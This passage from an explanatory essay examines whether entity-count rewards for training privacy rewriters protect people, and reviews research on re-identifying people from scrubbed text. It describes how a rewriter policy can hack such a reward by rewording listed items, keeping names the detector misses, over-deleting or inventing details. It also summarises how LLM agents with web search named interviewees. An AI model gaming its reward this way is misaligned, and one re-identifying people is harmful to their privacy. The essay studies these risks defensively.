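A defender of the count could reply that a third rewrite, "A patient was treated after a fall", is just as safe and earns the full 1. Nothing in the entity term favours the bakery version over this one. But nothing in it favours the safe version either, so the other terms in the reward decide between them. Suppose a utility score measures how much of the note's content survives, and gives the three rewrites 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Adding the two scores and applying GRPO's formula gives:

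| Rewrite | Entity reward | Utility | Total | Advantage | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 who runs a bakery, with the fall and the transplant | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.4 | Keller and, on average, 0.5 others |
| Patient at Northfield General, with the fall | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.15 | −1.0 | about 3,000 a year |
| Patient, with the fall | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.4 | about 3,000 a year |

The only rewrite that training makes more likely is the one that identifies her. The exact utility figures matter little, because any measure that rises with the amount of surviving detail will score the bakery version higher, and the entity term does not offset that advantage. Shi and colleagues' closeness-of-meaning term is such a measure, though their style and length terms would also affect the result.

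### Why training makes a weak score worse

A low entity count is a fair sign of care when no one is optimising for it, because someone who deletes a patient's name and town will probably also describe her job more vaguely. Training a model on the count weakens that connection. Among rewrites with no listed entities, training favours those with the most useful detail, and useful detail is often what identifies people.

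A model trained on an entity count can learn to reword listed strings while keeping the information in them. It could replace "3 March 2026" with "the first Tuesday in March 2026", which is the same date, or "Ashby" with "the town with the ruined abbey". *Need to Know* warns that a single matching rule invites this kind of evasion, so it penalises a rewrite that matches a listed item in either wording or meaning. This addresses paraphrases of listed items, but it doesn't protect details missing from the list, such as the bakery.

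Detector errors become more serious too. In one restaurant-and-bar review that Shi and colleagues reproduce, the writer mentions a bar called "Snake'n Jakes", and the detector marks only "Jakes" as a name. Their rewriter dropped the whole phrase, but it could have kept "Snake'n" without penalty. If a detector regularly misses some type of name, such as names in lower case, rewrites can keep those names and benefit from the detail without being penalized. Over many updates, the policy can learn to keep exactly the names the detector misses, and the same detector would then find no names in the output.

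Some systems exempt everything outside the list by design. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy reward that measures how much each sensitive phrase's replacement differs in meaning from the original. When the system runs, it copies all other text word for word. In the paper's example of a medical query, "cough up blood" and "fatigue" count as sensitive, while "a woman" and "cough" stay. If an unlisted phrase singles the patient out, the rewriter cannot change it.

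The policy can also score well by deleting too much. *Need to Know* reports that near-empty rewrites became the best strategy when its rewriter was retrained without the reward term for keeping task-relevant details. On medical questions, the share of relevant details that survived fell from 71.0% to 29.9%. Li and colleagues saw a milder form in PAPILLON, where some rewritten prompts omitted information that the outside model needed. Most rewards include some guard against excessive deletion. *GRASP* (2026), for example, combines a length limit with a minimum level of utility, on the grounds that the policy will exploit any weakness in the reward.

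An entity count also doesn't penalize false details, because it only covers entities that were in the source. In the bar review, Shi and colleagues' rewriter replaced the neighbourhood Old Metairie with an invented "Oakwood district". That may be good for privacy, but it could mislead anyone who uses the text, or point to some other real place. In *Need to Know*, a judge found that 7.2% of rewrites across the systems tested introduced sensitive details absent from the original, and one rewrite of a medical question added a pet Chihuahua.

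### Proxies and reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits a weak score in these ways, and they call the score a proxy because it stands in for the real goal. Reward hacking led DeepSeek-AI to prefer a plain rule to learned graders. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects the problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Economists found the same problem in pay schemes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites 1991 work by Holmström and Milgrom on incentives for workers whose efforts an employer can only partly observe. An employee whose pay depends on one measurable task has reason to neglect the others.

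*Robust Optimization* also cites Pan and colleagues, who classify the errors in proxies as wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. An entity count has all three errors. It gives a name the same weight as a date, it counts strings when the goal concerns how many people fit a description, and it covers only one source and one output, which leaves out what the attacker already knows.

Under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. The entity count meets this definition because a policy that always wrote the table's bakery version would score better on the count than one that always wrote the Northfield General version, but would protect Keller less.

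*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) summarises a theorem by Skalse and colleagues as showing that any non-trivial proxy can be exploited. If nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, calling a particular one hackable is a weak objection to it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that knowing that a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training produces does any harm.

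*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) sets out a more demanding definition of reward hacking. It applies only to proxies that track the true goal reasonably well under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. For an entity count, the test is whether a fully trained rewriter exposes people more than the untrained model does. It probably doesn't if the untrained model copies out full names, but if that model already writes vague summaries, training with a utility term could well increase exposure.

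In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derive the conditions under which optimising a reward that covers only some of the things a person cares about, without limit, drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step on the way to a goal can lead a policy to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

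*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* concerns an agent that moves between situations over time. Its result doesn't transfer directly to a rewriter, which produces one text and stops, although deleting names is also a means to protecting people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't transfer directly either, because training runs end and the harm from one note is greatest once a reader is certain that the patient is Keller. Their proposed remedies are more useful here. They suggest letting the reward refer to everything that matters, or letting people revise it as problems appear. A reward based on an entity list that nobody updates omits some of what matters and isn't corrected when problems appear.

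### What experiments have measured

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would train a policy on an entity count alone and then try to identify the people in its outputs. The closest experiment is the version of *Need to Know*'s rewriter without the term for relevant details. Its privacy term covered only listed items, and the rewriter learned to delete too much. *Need to Know* reports how many items leaked and how many relevant details survived, but not whether anyone could identify the users from the remaining text.

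The fully trained rewriter's reward is −1 if any listed item leaks. Otherwise, the reward depends on the share of relevant details that survive, with a deduction for excess length. On general queries, only 2.2% of the listed items leaked. GPT-4o-mini then checked the rewrites for other kinds of leak and flagged 39.6% of the rewrites because a combination of clues could re-identify someone.

This is the best available evidence that a policy can learn to remove nearly everything on its list and still leave identifying clues, but it has several weaknesses. The result rests on a judge's opinion that someone could be identified, not on actual identifications, and most of the queries were synthetic, so there was no real person to find. Some of the flagged clues may also be details the rewriter was supposed to keep because the task needed them. The paper gives no figure for the model before training,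 so the 39.6% is not evidence that training made anything worse.

The systems' results in that assessment resemble the reversed ranking in the baker table. PAPILLON had the fewest rewrites with a word-for-word leak (15.8%) and the most with an identifying combination of clues (50.8%). Presidio, a rule-based redaction program from Microsoft, had the most rewrites with a word-for-word leak (51.8%) and the fewest with an identifying combination (34.6%). Part of this may be an artefact of the flagging, because the judge rarely gave a rewrite more than one flag. A system with many rewrites flagged for word-for-word leaks therefore had fewer left to receive the other flag.

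*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes what clear evidence of overoptimisation would look like. Write $P_t$ for the average proxy score after $t$ steps of training, and $Q_t$ for performance on the real task at the same point, as someone else measures it. The sign to look for is

$$P_{t+1} - P_t > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad Q_{t+1} - Q_t < 0$$

In this pattern, the score goes up while real performance goes down. For a rewriter trained on an entity count, fewer entities would survive while attackers identified more people. The published studies do not report both trends. According to the paper, a policy can also exploit a proxy without this pattern, for example by raising the score while real performance stays flat.

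The limited evidence on training is mildly encouraging. On Yelp reviews, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.75 against Shi and colleagues' base model. Reinforcement learning cut this to 0.62, and further additions, including a memory of earlier writing styles, cut it to 0.51. So optimising a mixed reward made authors harder to recognise. The style components probably account for most of the improvement, since deleting place names seems unlikely to do much to disguise a person's punctuation habits. But Shi and colleagues never removed the entity term by itself, so their study can't confirm this.

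Researchers could easily miss an exploit because they often evaluate a model with the same score they trained it on. Shi and colleagues use the fraction of entities that survive as both the training penalty and an evaluation measure. *MemPrivacy* (2026), which trains a model to find private phrases in conversations, describes directly optimising the evaluation criterion as an advantage. A good result on such an evaluation shows that training worked, but it cannot reveal a fault in the criterion.

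### Leaks that the training outputs don't show

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model reveals in conversations unrelated to the training task. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models to answer 1,052 trivia questions, such as the birthday of a little-known person. The reward was 1 if the output contained the correct answer, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty. They report that the questions contained no email addresses or other private data.

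Before and after training, the researchers asked each model for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. They excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the employee's name. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, gave 31 correct addresses before training and 74 afterwards. The two smaller models went from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 27. When asked to list any Enron addresses, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 50 real ones before training and 83 afterwards.

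The model might just have become more likely to make up plausible addresses, so the researchers also asked about 100 invented employees. In the plotted training run, which used the smallest model, recall of the invented addresses stayed at zero. The share of genuine addresses among those DeepSeek-V3.1 gave barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%, and its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%. The most likely explanation is that practice at recalling obscure facts made other memorised facts easier to retrieve.

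The study covers only one company's emails and one type of personal data. It also reports each model at its best checkpoint, which probably makes the increase look larger than it would at a typical stopping point. Even so, a developer who scanned that training run's outputs for email addresses would probably not have noticed the change, because the model was answering trivia questions. An entity-removal reward would also miss the change, because it checks only for entities from the source text.

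It is unknown whether training on entity removal has the same side effect. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded their models for recalling obscure facts, which seems much more likely to make a model output memorised addresses than training it to leave names out. A developer could find out by asking the model, before and after training, for addresses it is known to have memorised.

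## How often is text re-identified after its entities are removed?

Published rates of re-identification run from about 3% to 85%. Most of the spread comes from whose text the researchers chose and what they counted as success. In nearly all of these experiments, a ready-made tool or a prompted model removed the identifying items. None tried to re-identify people from the output of a model trained with an entity count as its reward, which might leave more identifying information in the text.

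### What the tools leave in the text

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of tools. It uses 100 records from US census microdata (survey answers about individuals, without names), with five details from each, such as date of birth, state, occupation and marital status. The researchers added one invented direct identifier to each record, such as a phone number or an address. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, turned each record into a conversation at a doctor's appointment, with a chatbot or in a meeting.

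Twelve tools scrubbed the texts, and GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guessed the details from what was left. A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier. Otherwise, the researchers used Rocher and colleagues' formula for κ to estimate the chance that a match on the attacker's correct guesses would be the right person in the whole US population. The person also counted as re-identified if that chance was above one in five, which corresponds to fewer than five people fitting those details.

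The texts were worded in three ways. The easiest kind gives the details in their usual form. The second, harder kind gives them as slang, in odd formats or partly masked. The third kind only hints at the details and contains no direct identifier.

| Tool | Usual wording | Unusual wording | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
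| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| TEM | about 91% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
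| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The six tools from Azure to Textwash are entity detectors, TEM replaces words at random, and the rest are language models with instructions to remove personal information. Azure, Microsoft's commercial detector, did best on explicit details, but partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. When the details were only implied, the tools barely helped, since the attacker re-identified 32% of people from the original texts and 28% from the scrubbed ones. (UniNER's 37% is presumably noise, as there were only 100 texts of each kind.)

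With the usual wording, most tools removed the direct identifiers. The people who remained exposed were mostly identifiable from combinations of quasi-identifiers, which an entity count also misses. In a variation with nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifiers, the attacker still re-identified 60% of people after Presidio had scrubbed the text.

Krčo and colleagues also tried a method in which one language model guesses personal details and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. When given a list of exactly the details in the benchmark, this method cut re-identification to 2% on the easiest texts. The rate was 44% when the list had only a random five of those 15 details, and 56% with Presidio's standard list.

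These percentages all apply to people who were easy to single out from the start, because the researchers used a record only if its five details already gave a match more than a 90% chance of being correct. So 44% is the share of these highly exposed people whom an average tool left exposed. That figure doesn't measure how many people are that exposed. The scoring also helps the attacker by discarding wrong guesses. A real attacker who had guessed three details correctly and two wrongly would not know which to trust, and might search for a person who doesn't exist.

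The benchmark is lenient in another respect, because it measures risk against the whole country. The rewrite of the baker's note would pass, even though an attacker who knows the hospital's region could probably identify the baker.

### Finding a record by its content

Krčo and colleagues estimated whether the surviving details would single someone out. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, asked what an attacker who already knows a few things about a person could learn from a sanitised dataset. They split each record into short claims and gave the attacker three of them, chosen at random and reworded. A search program found the sanitised record that best matched those claims. A language model then compared that record with the person's original, claim by claim, and scored how much of the information remained.

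After Azure's detector blanked out the identifiers in a set of medical records, 74% of the original information was still available by this measure, compared with 85% when the records were not sanitised. The three claims alone, without any dataset, revealed about 20%. The detector therefore lowered the result by 11 points out of a possible 65 or so. On real conversations between users and ChatGPT, the figure after sanitising was also 74%.

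The 74% is a share of information, not people, and the publisher meant to release much of that information. People share medical records because of the symptoms and test results in them, which do harm mainly when someone can attach them to a patient. The rate at which the search found the right record is more informative here. It fell from 92% before sanitising to 79% afterwards for the medical records, and from 97% to 82% for the chats.

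Those rates depend on what the attacker knows. The first claims in a medical record usually give age, sex and main complaint, which a neighbour or colleague might know. With the first three claims, the search found 62% of the records that Azure's detector had processed. With the last three, it found 82%, but those are often laboratory results, which few outsiders would have. The patients are also fictional, because the records are case descriptions from American medical licensing questions, which examiners fill with telling detail. Real users wrote the chats, so the similar result on the chats is more persuasive.

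Xin and colleagues also tested a conventional privacy score based on how many words the matched record shares with the original. The Azure output scored 0.73 out of 1, where higher means more private, but the untouched records scored 0.71. Much of that apparent privacy came from a word-matching search that failed to find the right record once the attacker's claims had been reworded.

Re-identification depends just as much on the background text available to the attacker. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small language model fill in the masked items in 127 European court judgments. With a library of court summaries, legal reports and similar material, the best version restored 15.3% of the items exactly, and only 6.6% of the direct identifiers. When the library also held the original judgments, it restored 57.2%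 of all items and 81.5% of the direct identifiers. The second result mostly measures how well the model can look up answers in the original judgments. Even the first may overstate the risk of re-identification, because the library included articles that a language model had written from the original judgments.

### From a text to a name

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) named living people. It used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each member's posts, removed names, account handles and web links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 members correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. In two smaller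 tests on Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of them.

The 67% figure overestimates how often text without entities is re-identified. Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers but kept employers, universities and even the names of people the members knew, most of which an entity detector would have marked. The members were also easy to identify, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide who they are.

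Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this second bias and expect the attack to find a smaller share of ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for them, since nothing about ordinary profiles would make a careful attacker guess wrongly more often. Even if that is right, each name the agent gave would be less likely to be correct. If it again named 25 people wrongly out of 338 but found only 34 of the rest, 58% of the names it gave would be correct, down from 90%.

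A larger test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system found 45.1% of the matching accounts when its threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An updated version of the method used on the Netflix data found 0.1%. Every profile had a matching account in the pool, which made the task easier than a real search. When the threshold was set for 90% correct answers, increasing the pool from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 only reduced the share found from 68.3% to 55.2%.

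Another of their experiments shows that people become easier to re-identify as small details accumulate. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in two places, reduced their posts to film titles, ratings, dates and opinions, and tried to match each user's two sets. With 90% of their answers correct, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

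Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked scattered clues to real people while doing an ordinary task, so an attacker may not need to ask for a name. The agents made these links more often when asked to.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. It had redacted some details first. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists who took part to describe a recent project.

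Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model with web search to look for published work that 24 interviewed scientists had mentioned. The model found the right publications for six of them. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. The others narrowed the search to a few co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li checked the matches by hand against methods, results, timelines and team sizes, and rejected a seventh that the model had rated equally certain.

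Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Some participants had been frank about doubtful research practices or about their colleagues, and might not have been if they had expected readers to recognise them.

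Lermen and colleagues used their own agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. Those nine are 27% of the scientists they tried and 7% of all 125.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) later covered all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of those cases the model had only found the Anthropic dataset online. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for the others and for a few of those 60. They accepted a name if it appeared in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists than in other professions.

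"Verified" here means that the model kept giving the same answer. Nobody had a list of the true names, so a mistake that the model made every time would have counted as verified. The count of 43 could also be too low, because Wen and Li used a small model for most of the work and excluded anyone the model found in only two of four runs. Still, this is the best available figure for real text by people the researchers had not picked for being easy to find.

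### AgentDoxx

To get a list of true names, Wen and Li built interviews around 822 people whose identities they knew from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions. They collected facts about these people from the websites they had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview for each person in the style of the Anthropic interviews, describing employers and works without naming them, and the researchers redacted the direct identifiers that remained. Volunteers who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

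Wen and Li ran the attack with 15 configurations, each a language model with a particular reasoning setting, either with or without web search. The best five each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. An attacker with no answer key would do less well than these rates suggest, because a list of several candidates counted as correct if it included the right name. But for the six strongest configurations with search, between 89% and 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were right.

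All four models named more people with web search than without it. Without search, three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% of the people from memory, while an older, smaller model named 2.8%. With search, the main obstacle was finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models picked it out 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

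Re-identification depended heavily on how a person's work appears online. When only confident answers were counted, the configurations identified an average of 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are all indexed and together fit only one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast.

### What the 85.3% refers to

Wen and Li then tested whether scrubbing prevented identification in 143 of the 822 interviews. At least one of 12 configurations had already identified the person in each of the 143. Wen and Li sampled these interviews at random within groups based on how many configurations had succeeded. After Presidio masked the named entities, at least one of the 12 configurations still identified the person in 122 of the 143 interviews (85.3%).

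The 85.3% is a share of the people whom the models could already name before masking. Of the full set of 822 people, at least one configuration had named 506. If masking had failed at the same rate for all 506, about 430 people would have remained identifiable, or just over half of the full set.

The true number is probably lower, because the 143 people in the sample seem to be easier to identify than the 506. The best five configurations each named 95% to 97% of the sample, but only about 390 people in total, which is at most 78% of the 506.

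The combined rate of 85.3% after masking may be too low, because one model, Kimi K3, named exactly 85.3% on its own. Either no other model named anyone Kimi K3 had missed, or the figure is Kimi K3's own result and the combined rate is higher. The second seems more likely, because with a different defence the combined rate was 69%, well above the best single model's 57%.

| Treatment of the 143 interviews | Characters changed | Average of 12 configurations | Best configuration |
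|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redacting passages that a model predicts attackers would use | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking changed very little of the text because the interviews contained few named entities. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a length of time. The fall from 75.1% to 62.0% may overstate the effect of masking. Wen and Li selected interviews on which the models had already succeeded, sometimes by luck, so the models would probably have done somewhat worse on a second attempt even without masking.

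False details worked better, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. The false details also make the text inaccurate, which would be a poor tradeoff for a hospital.

The 822 people are also unusual. All of them had promoted themselves in public and linked to pages about their work, and 57% were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. The interviews were written from facts on those pages, so there was usually something for a search to find, even though Wen and Li excluded results from the forum. A private person's interview might contain equally distinctive facts that appear nowhere online.

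### Did the attackers already know the answers?

Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that published attacks on scrubbed text greatly overstate the danger. They object mainly that the attacker often had access to the answer. In one study they criticise, GPT-3 recognised 59% of celebrities from scrubbed biographies, but its training data had included their Wikipedia pages. In another, models trained on original court cases restored up to 18% of the masked names, while models trained on the masked versions restored none.

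They make a similar objection to a study of Swiss court rulings, in which GPT-4 named five of seven people with the help of newspaper articles. They say scrubbing could not have protected the names because they were already public. This objection goes too far, because matching a ruling to an article can attach a name to facts that no newspaper printed, as with Governor Weld's hospital record.

Ochs and Habernal don't think that synthetic text solves the problem. If similar models write the text and attack it, they may share biases, such as a preference for common names, and the resulting correct guesses don't show how well the attack would work on real documents. This objection applies to RAT-Bench, which used GPT-4.1 both to write the text and to attack it. It most affects the results for implied details, because GPT-4.1 was interpreting hints it had written itself. The objection matters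 less for Xin and colleagues. The exam questions are public, but their attack searches a set of sanitised records and doesn't depend on a model having memorised the originals.

In their own small test, Ochs and Habernal used 28 Czech court notices and the transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos, which their attacking model was unlikely to have seen. They masked the entities and gave the model three guesses at each. It recovered 5.5% of the masked items in the notices and 19.1% in the videos. Many of the names it got right belonged to figures like Buddha, and it never recovered the names of the people who had made the videos. Several correct guesses were possible only because the detector had missed another mention of the same item.

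This is useful evidence that models can't simply recover masked text. But recovering masked text is different from working out whom a text is about. An attacker could identify Maria Keller from her bakery without recovering her admission date, or recover "New York" in a travel video without learning who filmed it.

Ochs and Habernal conclude that only private documents, absent from any model's training data, would allow a fair test. Their university's ethics board refused to let them use leaked ones. The Anthropic interviews come fairly close to this standard. Li began the attack within a day of their release, so the model could not have memorised them. The model may well have been trained on the scientists' papers, but a real attacker would know those papers too. However, the interviews lack a list of true names. AgentDoxx includes true names, but its subjects are public people. No study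 so far combines private text with known identities.

Because of these objections, none of the rates can serve as an estimate for the general public, but the objections don't undermine the basic finding that an attacker can cheaply identify some people from text without names if their details are distinctive and also appear online. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves, because an attacker with an unfair advantage has it both before and after scrubbing. In both RAT-Bench and AgentDoxx, removing entities lowered the re-identification rate but left many of the most exposed people identifiable.

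### A clinical study with a reassuring result

A German-led team reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *The Text Beside the Image*, an article about the team's preprint, Maier (2026) writes that pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe" when enough detectors work together. The team ran 13 detectors over each document and replaced everything marked by at least one of them, usually with a realistic substitute. On 400 German hospital discharge letters, this caught 99.98% of the words in people's names. It also replaced many harmless words, especially in a collection of Enron e-mails.

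The preprint *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tests two attacks. One tries to match substitute names to real ones by comparing how often each substitute occurs with how common real names are, but it identified nobody. The only names the attacker obtained were a few that the detectors had missed and left in the text.

The other attack uses the words around a name to match the same person across documents. On the Enron e-mails, it ranked the right person first in 72% of cases before replacement and 0.9% afterwards. If the attacker could train on labelled examples, the rate after replacement was 3.9%. On the discharge letters, the trained attack did no better than guessing. When the team replaced only what at least two detectors had marked, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the simpler attack's success rate rose to 5.1%.

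This is good evidence that many detectors together can hide names, and that missed names are a serious leak. Maier's advice to spend money on finding more of the missed names is sensible. But neither attacker searched the web or compared a patient's story with facts known from elsewhere, which is how the agents identified the scientists. If the hospital replaced Maria Keller's name and town with invented ones, her note could pass both tests and still include her age, trade and transplant.

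## Would a longer list or a count of matching people repair the reward?

There are two obvious ways to repair a reward whose entity count misses the bakery. One is to lengthen the list until it covers ages, jobs and anything else that might identify someone. The other is to drop the list and estimate how many people fit the text. Specialists in disclosure control have used versions of both since around 2000, so there is much evidence on how they work and where they fail.

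### The 18 identifiers in Safe Harbor

The best-known long list is in HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, published in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. If a US hospital removes 18 types of identifier from its records and meets one further condition, HIPAA stops restricting what anyone does with the rest. Twelve types are numbers and addresses, such as phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and web addresses. The other six are names, places, dates, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs, and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also remove these details for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

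A hospital must remove location details more specific than the state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise, it must change those digits to 000. For dates connected with the patient, such as birth or admission, it may keep only the year. It may keep ages up to 89 but must merge higher ones into a single category of 90 or older. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's guide, adds that gender, ethnicity and other demographic details not on the list may remain.

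In the baker's original note, the rule would remove "Maria Keller" and "Ashby" and cut the date to "2026". It would leave her sex, her age and the transplant at 19. The hospital's name is a harder case because, under guidance from the US health department (HHS), hospitals need not remove the names of doctors and other providers, but "Northfield General" also points to an area much smaller than a state.

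The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives two examples in which removing the listed items is not enough. One record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. The other is of a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, which the news media had reported. However, a hospital that has merely read studies of re-identification does not count as having actual knowledge, because HHS wanted the method to stay simple.

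The rule has a provision for details that its list misses. A developer who turned the 18 types into a training reward would probably lose that provision, because a detector can't check what a hospital knows. The reward could also be stricter than the law in some cases. HHS says that a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes may stay if nobody can tell what it refers to, but an entity detector would mark it as a place.

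### What scrubbed hospital notes reveal

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what a language model could infer from patient notes after Philter, a standard tool, had removed the listed identifiers. They used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on scrubbed notes from 80% of the patients and tested it on another 10%. The model had to predict six things from a note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

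They also compared how well the model predicted a patient's borough from more or less of the note. AUC here is roughly the chance that the model ranks a patient from a given borough above one from elsewhere, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.0% |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.6% |
| The scrubbed note | 78.4% |
| The original note | 82.8% |

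The diagnosis reveals a little about where a patient lives because some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. Scrubbing the notes lowered the model's AUC by only 4.4 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that the rule allows. They may well be right, but the small drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AUC was only 82.8% even with the original notes. Either those notes seldom mentioned where patients lived, or the small model made poor use of that information. Any place names that Philter missed would also have raised the AUC on the scrubbed notes.

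The model recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising when the rule lets "she" and "pregnant" stay.

The researchers then tried to identify individual patients by filtering a database for those who matched the predictions and picking one at random. Their best success rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% they got by guessing the most common value of each attribute. An attack would reach that rate if the filtered group held 100 people and included the right patient 34% of the time.

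This attacker's database gave every patient's insurance type and the dates of their notes, which few outsiders would have. The success rate would also fall in a larger database, since ten times as many patients would mean about ten times as many matches to pick from. Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and get more than 800,000 exposed people, but the rate would not hold in a database that large. However, their attacker picked at random from the filtered group, while a real one would narrow it further using other details in the note, such as that the patient runs a bakery.

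### Why no list is long enough

In the Netflix attack, any film rating could help single someone out. Prose is even harder to cover with a list, because a hospital note can contain any fact, including a job, a hobby or the flood that closed the patient's shop.

Suppose the developer adds occupations to the list, and the model drops the bakery from the rewrite:

> A 34-year-old woman was admitted in early March after a fall. She had a kidney transplant at 19.

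On the earlier figures, about 1,250 women in the region are 34, so a stranger who knows only her age and sex can't pick her out. But her old schoolfriends know about the transplant. If one woman in 50,000 had a kidney transplant at 19 (another invented figure), we would expect only 1,250 ÷ 50,000, or 0.025, other 34-year-old women in the region to fit. For those friends, the transplant identifies her more surely than the bakery did.

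The developer could add past operations to the list. The note would then describe a 34-year-old woman admitted after a fall, which protects her fairly well but is useless to anyone studying falls among transplant patients. A list that included every fact somebody might recognise would cover nearly every informative word in the note.

Jiang and colleagues see this as an inescapable conflict, and cite the law professor Paul Ohm's claim that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". That claim depends largely on the word "perfectly". The words "after a fall" are useful and describe thousands of patients a year. A hospital can keep such a detail because so many people share it. This suggests counting the matching people directly.

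### k-anonymity

The standard way to count people in a table of records is k-anonymity, which dates from 1998. A table is k-anonymous if each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. A publisher achieves this by replacing exact values with broader ones, such as an age range for an age, or by deleting values and whole records. Here is an invented release from Northfield General with k = 3:

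| Group | Age | Sex | Area | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–39 | F | Ashby district | Kidney transplant |
| A | 30–39 | F | Ashby district | Kidney transplant |
| A | 30–39 | F | Ashby district | Kidney transplant |
| B | 40–49 | M | Ashby district | Heart disease |
| B | 40–49 | M | Ashby district | Heart disease |
| B | 40–49 | M | Ashby district | Influenza |

A neighbour who knows Keller's age, sex and district finds three records that could be hers and can't tell which one is. K has no agreed value. HHS says it should depend on who will receive the data, and 5 is a common choice.

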